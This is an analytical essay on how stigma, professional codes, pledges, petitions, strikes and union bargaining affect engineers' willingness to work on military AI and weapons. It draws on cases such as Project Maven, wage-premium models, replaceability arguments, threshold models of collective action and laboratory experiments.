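# Stigma, professional norms and union bargaining as restraints on military technology work

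## The tools and how each is meant to work

Engineers and scientists have tried for decades to keep their skills out of weapons and surveillance projects. Some use pledges, boycotts and codes of conduct to make the work shameful or unprofessional. Others use strikes and union bargaining to make refusal collective and expensive for the employer. Both approaches rely on the fact that armed forces and security agencies need civilian specialists, who can refuse the work.

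Artificial intelligence is the clearest current case. The US Department of Defense has funded AI research since the 1960s, and Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, report that the potential value of its AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4,323 million in 2023. Most of the people who can turn that money into working systems work in company and university laboratories. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, quotes Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind, telling researchers in 2019 to "vote with their feet" because "there aren't enough researchers to go around". Governments gain power from strong technology companies, so they have an incentive to rely on those companies rather than restrain them. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, gives this as a reason to look to workers.

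When has stigma changed what the members of a profession do? And how does stigma compare with bargaining, which is meant to raise the employer's costs rather than change people's opinion of the work?

### Shame and professional standing

Stigma is disapproval that attaches to people for the work they do and makes them lose standing, friends or future jobs. For example, a university department might refuse to interview a researcher because she spent two years at a drone manufacturer. The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote in 1963 of an attribute that is "deeply discrediting". Bruce Link and Jo Phelan's 2001 definition adds that the people who stigmatize others must have the power to do so. *On the definition of stigma* (Andersen, Varga and Folker, 2022) keeps that condition and repeats Link and Phelan's example of psychiatric patients who call their clinicians "pill pushers". The patients label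 and stereotype the clinicians, but the clinicians lose nothing because the patients cannot act on their contempt. Similarly, students who despise a missile designer cannot stigmatize him unless some of the people who share their view decide on jobs, grants or invitations.

Stigma also depends on the audience. Hudson, Patterson and Dong (2025), in *Organizational Stigma*, locate it "in the eye of the beholder". An engineer whose friends and colleagues all work in defence may never face disapproval.

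Stigma works on workers through peers and prospective employers, who penalise them for taking contested jobs. Workers respond by asking for more money, moving to another team or never applying. If enough people do so, the employer has to pay a wage premium, the extra pay needed to fill jobs that many people find wrong or shameful. The project slows only if that premium outgrows the budget, or if the employer cannot find a replacement (another worker or supplier to do what the refuser would have done). Nobody has to persuade the employer, but the process can take a very long time. *Discursive Struggles and Contested Stigma Extensions*, a study of the US tobacco industry from 1980 to 2016, identifies three phases of stigmatisation, and the first, a fight over whether the industry did harm, lasted twelve years.

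A professional norm is a shared expectation among members of an occupation about what work they should or should not do. Many AI researchers hold one against weapons that select and kill targets on their own, and by Belfield's count 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 open letter on the subject. Teachers and colleagues pass the norm on and disapprove of those who break it. Often they have nothing to disapprove of, because a graduate student who has absorbed the norm never considers a weapons job. The norm can hurt a project only if it reaches the people who would otherwise staff it, including those who trained elsewhere. It also has to last. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia describe technology companies that once kept military work as quiet as they could, because it drew bad reactions, and that now announce it.

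A professional code is a norm that a professional body has written down, with or without penalties for breaking it. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals, has a code that tells members to avoid harm. Nobody needs to belong to the society to write software, so expulsion would do little harm to an engineer's career. The society lacks gatekeeping power, the ability to stop someone practising, which a medical regulator has because it can take away a doctor's licence. A code backed by such power puts pressure on individuals through their profession. Someone reports a breach, the body investigates and removes the offender, and other members see this and decline similar work. This works only if the law or the customer insists on a licensed person, because otherwise the employer will hire an unlicensed one.

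A pledge is a public promise by individuals not to do a stated kind of work or take a stated kind of money. American physicists signed one against missile-defence research in the 1980s. *Weaving Privacy and Power (2022)* describes how the more recent #NoTechForICE campaign used student pledges to withhold labour from companies with US immigration-enforcement contracts. A pledge puts pressure on signers, because breaking a public promise is embarrassing, and on recruiters, who lose candidates. How many candidates they lose depends on how many signers would otherwise have taken the job.

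Researchers can also boycott an institution by pledging not to work with it. Belfield recounts that in April 2018, 50 researchers promised to end collaboration with every part of KAIST, a South Korean university, over concerns that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. The boycott would have affected every department, including those with no connection to the centre, which probably helps explain why KAIST responded quickly.

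### Pressure on the employer

A petition asks the employer to change course while its signers go on working. In February 2026, workers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed letters asking their companies to join the AI company Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of AI products (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, 2026). A signature by itself does the employer no harm. Managers who give way do so because of what they think may come next, such as resignations, bad press or lost customers.

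Large technology companies' exposure to that threat is debatable. Belfield expects companies that sell to the public to be more vulnerable than a firm like Palantir, a data-analysis contractor with a few large clients, because consumers can take their business elsewhere. But Vergne (2012), in *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations*, found that in the global arms industry between 1996 and 2007, firms that also belonged to other categories of business drew less disapproval, because the other business diluted attention to the stigma. Both effects can apply to Google, since fewer people think of it as a military supplier and those who do can switch search engines.

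A strike is a joint stoppage of work in support of a demand. *The right to strike* (2023), by the ILO Committee of Experts, which reviews how countries apply international labour conventions, describes strikes as the most visible form of collective action and often a last resort. In November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment, and the protest helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff. A strike harms the employer directly through lost output, while the strikers risk their pay and perhaps their jobs. The result depends on which side can better withstand a failure to agree, and Belfield defines bargaining power by that comparison.

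The effect of a strike is harder to judge for military AI, because a model already installed on a classified network keeps running when its developers stop work. They can withhold only maintenance and the next version, so a one-day strike would probably do the customer very little harm, but a long one might do a lot.

A political strike is a stoppage aimed at a government policy or a customer's conduct instead of the strikers' own pay and conditions, as when dockers refuse to load arms for a war they oppose. The employer bears the loss for a decision someone else made, and must then drop the customer or press it to change. A customer that is a government at war may not care. Political strikes also have less legal protection than strikes over pay and conditions. In the Council of Europe's *Statement of Interpretation on Article 6§4*, the committee that interprets the European Social Charter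 places strikes against a government generally outside that article, except when they defend collective bargaining itself. The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) affirms that the convention protects the right to strike but leaves the right's scope and conditions open.

Collective bargaining is the negotiation of employment terms between an employer and a union acting for a defined group of workers. A typical demand in this field is the right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports this demand among union organisers in London. Bargaining first requires union recognition, which is the employer's acceptance, voluntary or ordered by law, that the union bargains for the group. British unions can ask a government body, the Central Arbitration Committee, for a ballot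 whose result binds the company. Two unions did so for Google DeepMind staff in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

Bargaining has more steps than any other tool. Workers join a union, the union wins recognition, and it demands a right to opt out of military work. The employer agrees if it expects a dispute to cost more than the concession. An engineer can then refuse to work on a military project without being punished, but the other engineers are still on it. The right might suit management, since objectors leave the project quietly instead of organising their colleagues. The project stops only if a large share of the qualified staff use the right or the union wins a say over which contracts the company accepts.

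Workers who have tried these tools tend to believe that the more effective ones are also riskier. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, showed activists from Google and Microsoft sets of four actions, drawn from a list of 37, and asked which had the most and least impact and which carried the most and least risk. The impact and risk rankings correlated at 0.58. Among forms of protest, strikes and disruptive workplace actions ranked highest on both. The activists also thought that resigning in open protest had much more impact than resigning quietly and was only slightly riskier. Only five people completed a full set of comparisons, and the rankings reflect activists' beliefs, which may differ from what employers respond to.

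### Five levels of effect

People who call a protest a success may mean any of five different outcomes, ordered here by how far each is from the worker's own mind.

| Level | What would count as evidence | How the effect can end there |
|---|---|---|
| Stated attitudes | Anonymous surveys that repeat the same questions over time | People object in a survey and take the job anyway |
| Individual refusals | Resignations, declined offers and transfers, with the reason on record | The employer hires replacements |
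| Project staffing | Posts that stay empty, higher pay for the same skills, missed deadlines | The employer pays the premium or moves the work to another office |
| The employer's contracts | The employer cancels a contract, lets it lapse, does not bid, or wins enforceable limits | The customer buys from another company |
| The state's military capability | A system arrives late, performs worse or never enters service | A later government restarts the programme |

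The gap between the first two levels exists partly because people who object to military work can't refuse it if they don't know what their work is for. Hossam Nasr, a Microsoft engineer profiled in In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, worked on the company's cloud service without knowing that the Israeli military used it. Some workers who do know leave. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Those departures belong to the second level, and the survey doesn't show whether any product suffered.

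Abdalla reports that some technology companies have also cut the link between staffing and contracts in advance, by accepting clauses that bar them from ending a contract because of worker pressure. Changing a contract's wording may also have no practical effect. In 2026 the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" clauses, which let a government customer use an AI system for any purpose the law allows. Google's agreement adds that its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts whom Nolan (2026) consulted for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* concluded that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. An employee who had campaigned for such language could therefore claim success at the fourth level without having any effect at the fifth.

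Protest by individual employees can also affect what a whole company does. In 2018, several employees resigned from Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google gave up the contract, although a company of its size could have replaced the people who left.

### The missing comparison

Organisers cite Project Maven more than any other case. The public learned of Google's role in March 2018, about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The timing suggests that the letter influenced the decision, but its effect cannot be measured directly because nobody observed what Google would have done without it. The effect on military capability is even harder to estimate, because one must also guess how the programme would have fared had Google stayed.

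Events in 2026 seem to offer a comparison with 2018, since the company, customer and tool were the same. Close to 600 Google employees signed a letter against the new Pentagon agreement, and the total later reached about 1,000, but Google went ahead. So much else had changed since 2018 that this doesn't show petitions have stopped working. As Nolan reports, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon had other suppliers. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, so managers could see the consequences of refusing. Layoffs had weakened the staff's position, and Google had closed internal mailing lists that the 2018 organisers had used. Any of these changes might explain the result, and some might also explain the smaller number of signatures.

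The record of cases is incomplete and skewed. Abdalla searched US newspapers for actions by Google and Microsoft workers and found 153, which overlapped by only about 40% with an existing database of such actions. Both sources miss contracts that companies never bid for because their managers expected a revolt, which makes protest look weaker than it is. They also miss petitions that failed before any journalist heard of them, which makes protest look stronger.

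Stock returns give a partial measure of one cost of stigma. Sadri, Piazza and colleagues (2023), in *The disparate economic outcomes of stigma*, linked public condemnation of arms producers between 1998 and 2016 to "abnormal" stock returns. An abnormal return is the actual return on a given day minus the return that a statistical model predicts for that day had nothing unusual happened (AR = R − E(R)). Adding up the daily abnormal returns around an event gives its cumulative effect. They found that condemnation can lower returns, particularly when the critics have recognised authority over the matter, as charities and the media do on harm, politicians on illegality, and investors on unethical affiliations.

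The method works because share prices are available for many firms on every trading day. A weapons programme has no comparable daily data, and the contractor's share price can fall even if the weapon arrives on time. For a single contract, the best substitute is usually the company's internal record of what managers feared and which alternatives they considered, but companies seldom release it.

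## Theory: when refusal reduces the work and when it only changes who does it

Any claim about what a refusal achieved depends on a theory of how employers and other workers respond. The simplest theory compares the number of people willing to do the work with the number the project needs.

### The pool of willing workers

Suppose a military AI project needs 50 specialists and pays a fixed salary. If 1,000 people have the right skills and 60% of them would take the job, the project has 600 candidates. A campaign then stigmatizes the work, and willingness falls to 20%. That is a large change in the profession's attitudes, but the project still has 200 candidates, or four for every post.

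Now suppose only 60 people have the right skills. At 60% willingness the project can hire 36 of them, so it is 14 people short before the campaign starts. At 20% it can hire only 12 and is 38 short.

In general, if N people have the skills, a share p of them are willing and the project has R posts, the shortage is R − pN (or zero, if pN is larger than R). Stigma reduces staffing only if it pushes p below R/N. This threshold is 5% in the pool of 1,000 and 83% in the pool of 60.

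The size of the real pool depends on who is counted. Belfield cites estimates of the world's AI talent ranging from 22,400 to 300,000 people. Fifty specialists are about 0.2% of the lower figure, and no campaign is likely to reduce the share of people willing to do the work that far. But a military project can't hire from the whole world. It may need people who can get a security clearance, live near a particular site and have years of experience with one kind of system, and perhaps only a few dozen meet all those conditions.

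A campaign that looks harmless to any single project can still leave a whole sector short of staff, because employers recruit from the same pool. If five projects each need 50 specialists from the pool of 1,000, they need 250 in total, and if willingness falls to 20%, they will be 50 short. A project's needs can also shrink. If software took over enough of the work that 12 people could do the rest, the project with 60 potential recruits would have no shortage even after the campaign.

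### What the employer has to pay

An employer that is short of staff can raise salaries. Adam Smith made this argument in 1776 about actors, opera singers and opera dancers, whose high pay he attributed to the disgrace of performing for money. He expected their pay to fall if the public stopped looking down on them, because more people would take up the work.

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, turn this into a model. A worker accepts a job if

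w − c − θI ≥ u

where w is the wage, c is the effort the job takes, u is the value of the worker's best alternative, I is how immoral people consider the job, and θ is how much this worker minds doing immoral work. The term θI is the extra pay that this worker needs because of the stigma. An employer with 50 posts fills them with the people who need the least extra pay. If it pays everyone the same wage, the fiftieth of these people sets the premium for all of them.

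If the extra pay people want is spread evenly between nothing and $200,000 a year, the fiftieth least reluctant person in the pool of 1,000 wants about $10,000, which adds $500,000 to the project's annual wage bill. In the pool of 60, the fiftieth person wants about $167,000, and the wage bill rises by $8.3 million. If the stigma doubles, both sums double. Even $8.3 million is only about 0.2% of the potential value of the Pentagon's AI-related spending in 2023, so a government that cares about the project can probably afford it, though a university laboratory or a start-up might not be able to.

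Schneider and colleagues also found the premium in Swiss wage data and in laboratory markets. But a premium shows only that some people did not take the work at the old wage, and the project may still have had everyone it needed.

### "Someone else will do it"

People who take contested jobs often say that refusing would change nothing because someone else would do the work. The philosopher William MacAskill gives a careful version of this argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He considers an altruistic graduate who could earn a high salary at a petrochemical company and give much of it away. Such jobs attract more applicants than there are posts, so if she declines, the company hires somebody else and emits about as much carbon dioxide as before. If she accepts, she harms nobody who would otherwise have been safe, and her donations help people. MacAskill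 lists the arms industry among the "morally controversial" careers to which the argument can apply, but excludes "reprehensible" ones, such as work as a concentration camp guard.

MacAskill also says that controversial careers pay more because fewer people want them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that there are always more applicants than posts. If an employer has to raise pay to fill its posts, another refusal raises pay a little further, and at some point the employer will decide to leave a post unfilled.

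Economists can estimate how much difference one refusal makes on average. In *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours concludes that one more person entering an occupation adds between zero and one jobs. The same reasoning works in reverse for a refusal. When one worker withdraws, the wage rises slightly, which attracts other workers and leads employers to cut posts. If a small rise in the wage attracts s workers and eliminates d posts, each refusal reduces employment by d/(s + d) on average. For example, if a rise of $1,000 attracts 30 workers and eliminates 10 posts, each refusal removes an average of a quarter of a post, because about one in four removes a whole post and the rest change nothing.

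In occupations with a fixed number of places, such as medical training in Britain, one person's decision has almost no effect on the total number of workers, so d is near zero. In very specialised jobs, where an employer takes anyone who is good enough and still has vacancies, each person who joins adds almost one worker to the total, so d is close to one. A weapons programme could be at either extreme. If the government has fixed the number of posts and will pay whatever it takes to fill them, refusal changes only who does the work. If the programme can't find enough people at any realistic salary, each refusal leaves a post empty.

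The best reply to the replacement argument is therefore that some skills are scarce, but it applies to only a few people. The AI researcher Alex Turner's strategy is the extreme case, because it relies on one irreplaceable executive.

Refusal can also matter when a replacement does exist. The employer may need six months to find and train the new person. That delay matters a lot if the system is meant for a war already under way, but very little if it will be in service for thirty years. The replacement may also cost more, as in the model above, or be worse at the job. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* points out that employers usually offer a job to their best candidate first, and the next best can be much worse. The replacement also leaves a vacancy elsewhere, perhaps on another weapons project, or perhaps in a hospital, in which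 case the refusal has moved a specialist out of medicine. 80,000 Hours once used the replacement argument as a partial defence of harmful jobs, and it apologised for making the idea look simpler and more important than it is.

A refusal is also a signal to other people, who may then refuse too. The philosopher Jonathan Glover considered this kind of effect in a 1975 essay about people who say their own actions make no difference. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises the essay, whose examples include a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. Glover accepts that consequences can't make an act wrong if it truly changes nothing. But he thinks people often overlook "spirals", in which a small act affects what others do. For example, a political party that loses a few votes looks less worth voting for, and so loses more.

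Glover also argues that an effect too small to notice still counts. In his example, 100 bandits each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' plates. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the thefts leave every villager without lunch, and each bandit is responsible for one lunch's worth of harm. By the same reasoning, if 100 refusals together delay a weapon by a year, each deserves credit for a few days of the delay, even if no manager could tell which days it caused.

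The replacement argument can become true because people believe it. If everyone expects someone else to take the job anyway, fewer people refuse, and the employer does find replacements easily. An experiment presented by Giorgia Romagnoli at the University of Bologna separated the effect of this reasoning from the effect of the least moral trader deciding how much a market sells, and found that the reasoning did more to erode moral behaviour. Experience of the market also led participants to think others less moral than they were. This resembles pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what their peers think and so believe their own view is rarer than it is. A visible norm might weaken the excuse, and the experiments in *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) are consistent with that.

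### Who remains after the objectors leave

In the model of Schneider and colleagues, the people who accept stigmatised work are those with the lowest θ, so a campaign that makes weapons work more shameful also fills weapons laboratories with the people who worry least about harm. If a project needs 50 people and 200 are still willing, the campaign hasn't reduced the work and may have made the staff less careful. Bernard Williams describes a similar case in which George, who opposes chemical weapons, hears that if he turns down a job at a chemical weapons factory, it will go to someone who would pursue the work with much more enthusiasm.

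The harm done when a less scrupulous person replaces a scrupulous one depends on how much freedom the staff have. An engineer who can insist on another round of safety tests, or report that a targeting system misidentifies civilians, may prevent harm that a less scrupulous colleague would let through. MacAskill gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his munitions factories less efficiently than another manager would have and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Few employees have that much control over what they make. MacAskill also concedes that people who take such jobs may gradually adopt their colleagues' values.

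Schneider and colleagues looked for the effect in a laboratory market where workers could give up some pay to make their work less harmful. People who had shown less concern for morality did sort into the immoral job. Yet workers in that job reduced its harm more often than workers in a beneficial job increased its benefit. The researchers hadn't expected this and aren't sure why it happened, though they have some evidence that the higher pay made generosity easier. The result makes the selection worry less alarming, but because it compares two kinds of job, it doesn't show whether more scrupulous people in the immoral job would have reduced the harm further.

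### Why similar groups behave differently

So far we have treated willingness as a number that a campaign can lower. In practice, people look at what others are doing before they decide, which makes the outcome much harder to predict.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied decisions of this kind in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. His main example is a riot. A hundred people stand in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, so the person with threshold 1 joins in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

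If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The two crowds differ by one person, yet the original crowd produces 100 rioters and the new one produces a single rioter. A newspaper would describe the original crowd as a mob of radicals and the new one as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

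Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have acted by time t. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops when F(r) = r. In another of Granovetter's examples, 100 people have thresholds that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25. No more than about six people riot while the standard deviation is below about 12.2, but almost everyone riots when it is just above that value.

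Granovetter names strikes as an application, and expects teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it. A petition against a weapons contract is similar, since it is safer to be the thousandth signatory than the third. Two companies whose engineers hold nearly identical views could therefore see different results, with a mass protest at one and an embarrassing failure at the other. Chance alone could cause this difference. If groups of 100 people are drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, at most one person will act in more than half of the groups.

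Whether people join also depends on whom they can see. Suppose someone with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100 where 48 have acted, and she gives friends twice the weight of strangers. If 15 of her 20 friends have joined, she sees participation as 63/120, or 52.5%, and joins too. Internal mailing lists let employees see when colleagues they know have joined. When a company closes its lists, as Google did, turnout can fall without anyone changing their mind about military work.

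Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, tested what happens when people sometimes act a little before or after their threshold is reached, as real people do. In one version of their model, a person whose threshold is one percentage point above the current turnout still has about a 45% chance of acting in each round. The missing person with threshold 1 in Granovetter's example then matters much less, because someone with threshold 2 will probably act before long. A small amount of randomness made outcomes more predictable, and could also start a movement in a group where nobody was willing to go first. These effects were stronger in larger groups. Granovetter's example may therefore exaggerate how much depends on one person in a company with thousands of engineers. But his more general warning, that one can't infer people's opinions from the number who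 act, still holds.

### Leaving, complaining and organising

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is doing badly. Exit means leaving, and voice means staying and trying to change it. An engineer who objects to a drone contract can resign or argue against it at work.

Exit can weaken voice by removing the people who would have argued. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts how Hirschman came to this idea while trying to explain why Nigeria's railways competed so poorly with trucks. The businesses that cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to trucks. The railways had government subsidies, so their managers didn't much mind the lost revenue. Hirschman thought the same could happen to public schools when the parents who care most about education move their children to private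 ones. This is another form of the selection worry, and a company that can easily replace employees who object might prefer that they leave.

Freeman and Medoff (1979), in *The Two Faces of Unionism*, give two reasons why individual workers seldom speak up. First, an employer can fire a worker who protests. Second, many features of a workplace are public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to obtain them, so each worker is tempted to "let Harry do it". Suppose that 5,000 employees would each give $1,000 to see a weapons contract end, but that organising the campaign would cost one of them $20,000 in lost pay and promotion. Ending the contract is worth $5 million to the group, but no employee gains by being the organiser. A union addresses this free-rider problem by spreading the cost through dues and paid staff, and it can protect the people who speak up.

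The problem is less severe for personal refusal. Someone who turns down a weapons job because she doesn't want to be involved gets what she wanted even if nobody else refuses, but she can't get the contract cancelled by herself. So one would expect conscience alone to produce a small but steady number of refusals, and campaigns to cancel contracts to depend much more on organisation and legal protection.

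Freeman and Medoff also argue that unions change whose preferences count. Without a union, an employer responds most to the marginal worker, the one about to leave, who tends to be young and mobile. A union's leaders are elected, so it is more likely to follow the median member. If 100 of a company's 1,000 engineers feel strongly enough to resign over a military contract and the rest don't care, the resignations might hurt the company badly, especially if the 100 have rare skills, but a union vote against the contract would fail. If 600 object mildly, nobody resigns, but a union could bargain over the contract. Stigma is therefore better suited to strong objections from a few engineers, and bargaining to mild objections from a majority.

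### AI workers as experts and as employees

In 2020, Belfield applied two bodies of theory to AI workers. The first treats them as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs and aims and whom policymakers recognise as authorities. Nuclear scientists and strategists played this role in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The second treats AI workers as employees who bargain with management. Belfield took five conditions for experts' success from a 2013 review by Cross, and five for workers' success from a 2010 article by Dau-Schmidt and Ellis.

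| Condition for success | Belfield's assessment in 2020 | Belfield's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **As experts** | | |
| The issue is uncertain and prominent | Met | Novelty fades, complexity remains |
| Experts have access to decision-makers and understand them | Met | Access continues |
| Good data exist, the issue is technical, and experts' aims fit official norms | Mostly met | Better data, except on harm from autonomous weapons |
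| The decision is at an early or technical stage | Met | Terms of debate become fixed |
| Experts are credible and more united than their opponents | Met | Unity uncertain |
| **As employees** | | |
| The employer's product makes disagreement costly | Met: products need upkeep and consumers can leave | Little change |
| The structure of bargaining favours workers | Not met: few unions, many non-disclosure agreements | Slight improvement possible |
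| Production depends on workers who are hard to replace | Met | Weaker if work shifts from research to implementation |
| Demand for labour exceeds supply | Met: newcomers could earn $300,000 to $500,000 | Unclear, since both will grow |
| Workers are committed to collective action | Fairly well met | Unclear, since newcomers may not share the culture |

The largest change since then is that critics are now trying to reopen a settled practice. In 2018 hardly anyone had settled what an AI company should do for the military, but by 2026 several large companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Those terms also put experts who wanted tighter limits in direct conflict with official policy. Google signed its agreement despite a letter from ordinary staff, so access to managers has helped less than Belfield expected, at least for them.

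It is harder to tell whether AI workers have become less united. The smaller number of signatures at Google in 2026 may mean that employees care less about military work or that they are more afraid. Granovetter's model gives a reason not to conclude from the numbers alone that they care less.

The layoffs at Google are weak evidence about demand for its scarcest researchers. Belfield thought only a slight improvement in the structure of bargaining was possible. The request for a union ballot at Google DeepMind goes further than that, but contract clauses that rule out withdrawal under pressure from workers favour employers. Workers also have less leverage in military work because an installed model keeps running without them and the customer is a government.

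In an appendix, Belfield describes employees, managers and the government as "veto players", actors who must all agree before the status quo can change. In 2020, the status quo was that few leading American AI organisations worked on autonomous weapons. Belfield suggested that managers and officials had thought they were the only two players and were unprepared for the employees. But one company's employees can veto only that company's participation. Once the Pentagon had several suppliers, the work could have gone ahead elsewhere even if Google's staff had won completely. As with individual specialists, a company's refusal reduces the work only if too few willing suppliers remain to do it.

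### What the theories predict

These theories make predictions that evidence from surveys, professions and workplaces can contradict:

- The same fall in willingness should leave posts empty where few people have the skills, and only raise pay, or do nothing, where many do. Empty posts after a boycott in a large, general occupation would count against the model.
- Where a government protects a project's budget, stigma should increase its cost more than it reduces its staff. Projects with tight budgets should shrink.
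- After a wave of resignations, internal objections should become rarer, because the likeliest objectors have gone. If they become more common, the resignations probably worked as a signal to those who stayed.
- Workplaces with similar private opinions should differ widely in how many people protest, and turnout should respond to whether employees can see each other's choices. If anonymous surveys predict turnout well, thresholds matter less than Granovetter's examples suggest.
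- Legal protection and union membership should increase participation in campaigns more than they increase personal refusals.
- Unions should take up military work where a majority of members object, even mildly. Small groups with intense objections should appear mainly in the record of resignations.
- A victory at one company should affect the state's military capability only if other suppliers are unable or unwilling to take over the work.

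## Experiments on morally contested jobs, codes and perceived norms

In the model of the willing pool, people give up pay to avoid work they consider wrong, and some give up much more than others. Experiments are well suited to testing this assumption because a researcher can change one feature of a job for randomly chosen participants while keeping the rest the same. Schneider and colleagues ran two experiments on morally contested work and compared the results with Swiss wage records.

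### What the arms industry pays

The researchers first measured how immoral people consider different industries. In Zurich, 177 students rated 20 industries on a scale from −1 (very moral) to 1 (very immoral). Weapons and ammunition manufacturing scored highest, at 0.71, followed by tobacco manufacturing at 0.47. The researchers had picked these industries themselves, which could have biased the results, so they asked research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis to choose ten industries and drew 40 more at random. Arms manufacturing again scored highest, at 0.60 among a new group of students and 0.45 in a broadly representative sample of 303 Swiss residents.

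The researchers then compared the ratings with hourly wages from 2010 to 2016, adjusting for age, education, experience, region and several other differences. In the first set of industries, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived immorality went with 14.8% higher pay. In the second set, the figure was 7.4% using the students' ratings and 9.1% using the public's. These estimates are fairly imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the 14.8% figure runs from 6.7% to 22.9%.

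In a separate calculation for the arms industry alone, workers earned about 41% more than workers in ordinary industries before any adjustment, and about 16% more after it. The adjusted premium in tobacco manufacturing was about 33%, even though people disapproved of tobacco less, so disapproval can't be the only cause of these premiums. Tobacco companies may make larger profits and share some of them with their staff.

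### A labour market in the laboratory

To isolate the effect of immorality, Schneider and colleagues created a job that they could make honest or dishonest without changing the effort it took. In 2017 they divided 240 participants into markets of six, who competed for work over 15 rounds. The job was to advise a stranger which of ten options to choose. Nine options earned the stranger one Swiss franc and paid for a child's malaria treatment through UNICEF. The tenth earned the stranger nothing and took a treatment away.

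In 12 of the markets, workers had to recommend one of the good options. In the other 28, they had to recommend the harmful one and write that it would save the most children. The strangers followed the advice they received 84% of the time. Workers named the lowest wage they would accept, and a computer acting as the employers hired those who asked for the least.

The dishonest job paid on average 2.58 francs more per round than the honest job, whose wage was falling towards 2.90 francs. The gap grew over the 15 rounds, although one might expect it to shrink as people watch others earn good money and lose their scruples. Employers filled about 1.2 fewer jobs per round in the dishonest markets, a drop of roughly a quarter.

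Before the market opened, participants played a game in which they could earn more by lying about the roll of a die, at someone else's expense. A little over a quarter lied for gain. In the dishonest markets, the liars offered to work 91% of the time, compared with 62% for everyone else. More than a fifth of the others never offered to, although they could have asked for up to 50 francs. The two groups behaved almost identically in the honest markets, so the liars weren't just keener to earn money.

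About a week earlier, the same participants had rated their willingness to work in various real industries. On a scale from 0 to 1, those who later lied were 0.23 less willing to work in a "very immoral" industry than in a neutral one, and the gap was 0.31 among the rest. Even people who lie for money apparently prefer to avoid a disreputable employer. If these answers predict real choices, a campaign against weapons work would also put off many unscrupulous people, though somewhat less strongly than others, which would reduce the selection worry without removing it.

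### Refusing when refusal changes nothing

Participants in the first experiment had a practical reason to refuse contested jobs, since leaving a job unfilled could prevent a stranger from getting bad advice. Schneider and colleagues removed that reason in a second experiment in 2023 with 354 participants. Each market now had exactly four contested jobs per round, and simulated workers filled any that the participants refused.

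The job required a worker to choose the false statement that gun violence is an uncommon cause of death among American minors, for the researchers to show to people in the United States. The worker also moved 0.60 francs from Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against them. The worker could give up 0.20 francs of pay to reduce this transfer to 0.40 francs. Participants knew that the simulated workers never did this.

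A person who cared only about consequences would therefore have taken the job and reduced the harm, much as MacAskill's altruistic graduate might take a post at the petrochemical company. Most of the scrupulous participants did offer to work, but they were more reluctant than those who had lied in the die game. They offered 79% of the time, compared with 97%, and asked for an average of 1.98 francs instead of 1.13. One participant left the room and gave up the earnings, knowing that this would not affect the donations.

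Over the last five rounds, the gun job paid 0.95 francs. A mirror-image job, in which workers spread the true statement and moved money to Everytown, paid about 0.60 francs. It offered the same opportunity to do good at the same cost, yet scrupulous people were no keener on it than anyone else. The researchers conclude that people mainly want to avoid being involved in immoral work themselves, and respond much less to what their refusal will achieve.

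This helps campaigners in one respect, because they can persuade people to refuse without first convincing them that refusing will stop the weapon. An engineer who isn't refusing in order to stop it may not change her mind when told that someone else will build it anyway.

Employers can easily accommodate refusals that come from a wish to stay out of the work. A transfer from the targeting team to the payroll software team would fully satisfy an engineer with this motive. An employer could also make people feel less involved by dividing a weapon into general-purpose components or by not telling them who the customer is. The wish to stay out also discourages scrupulous people from taking a contested job to make it less harmful.

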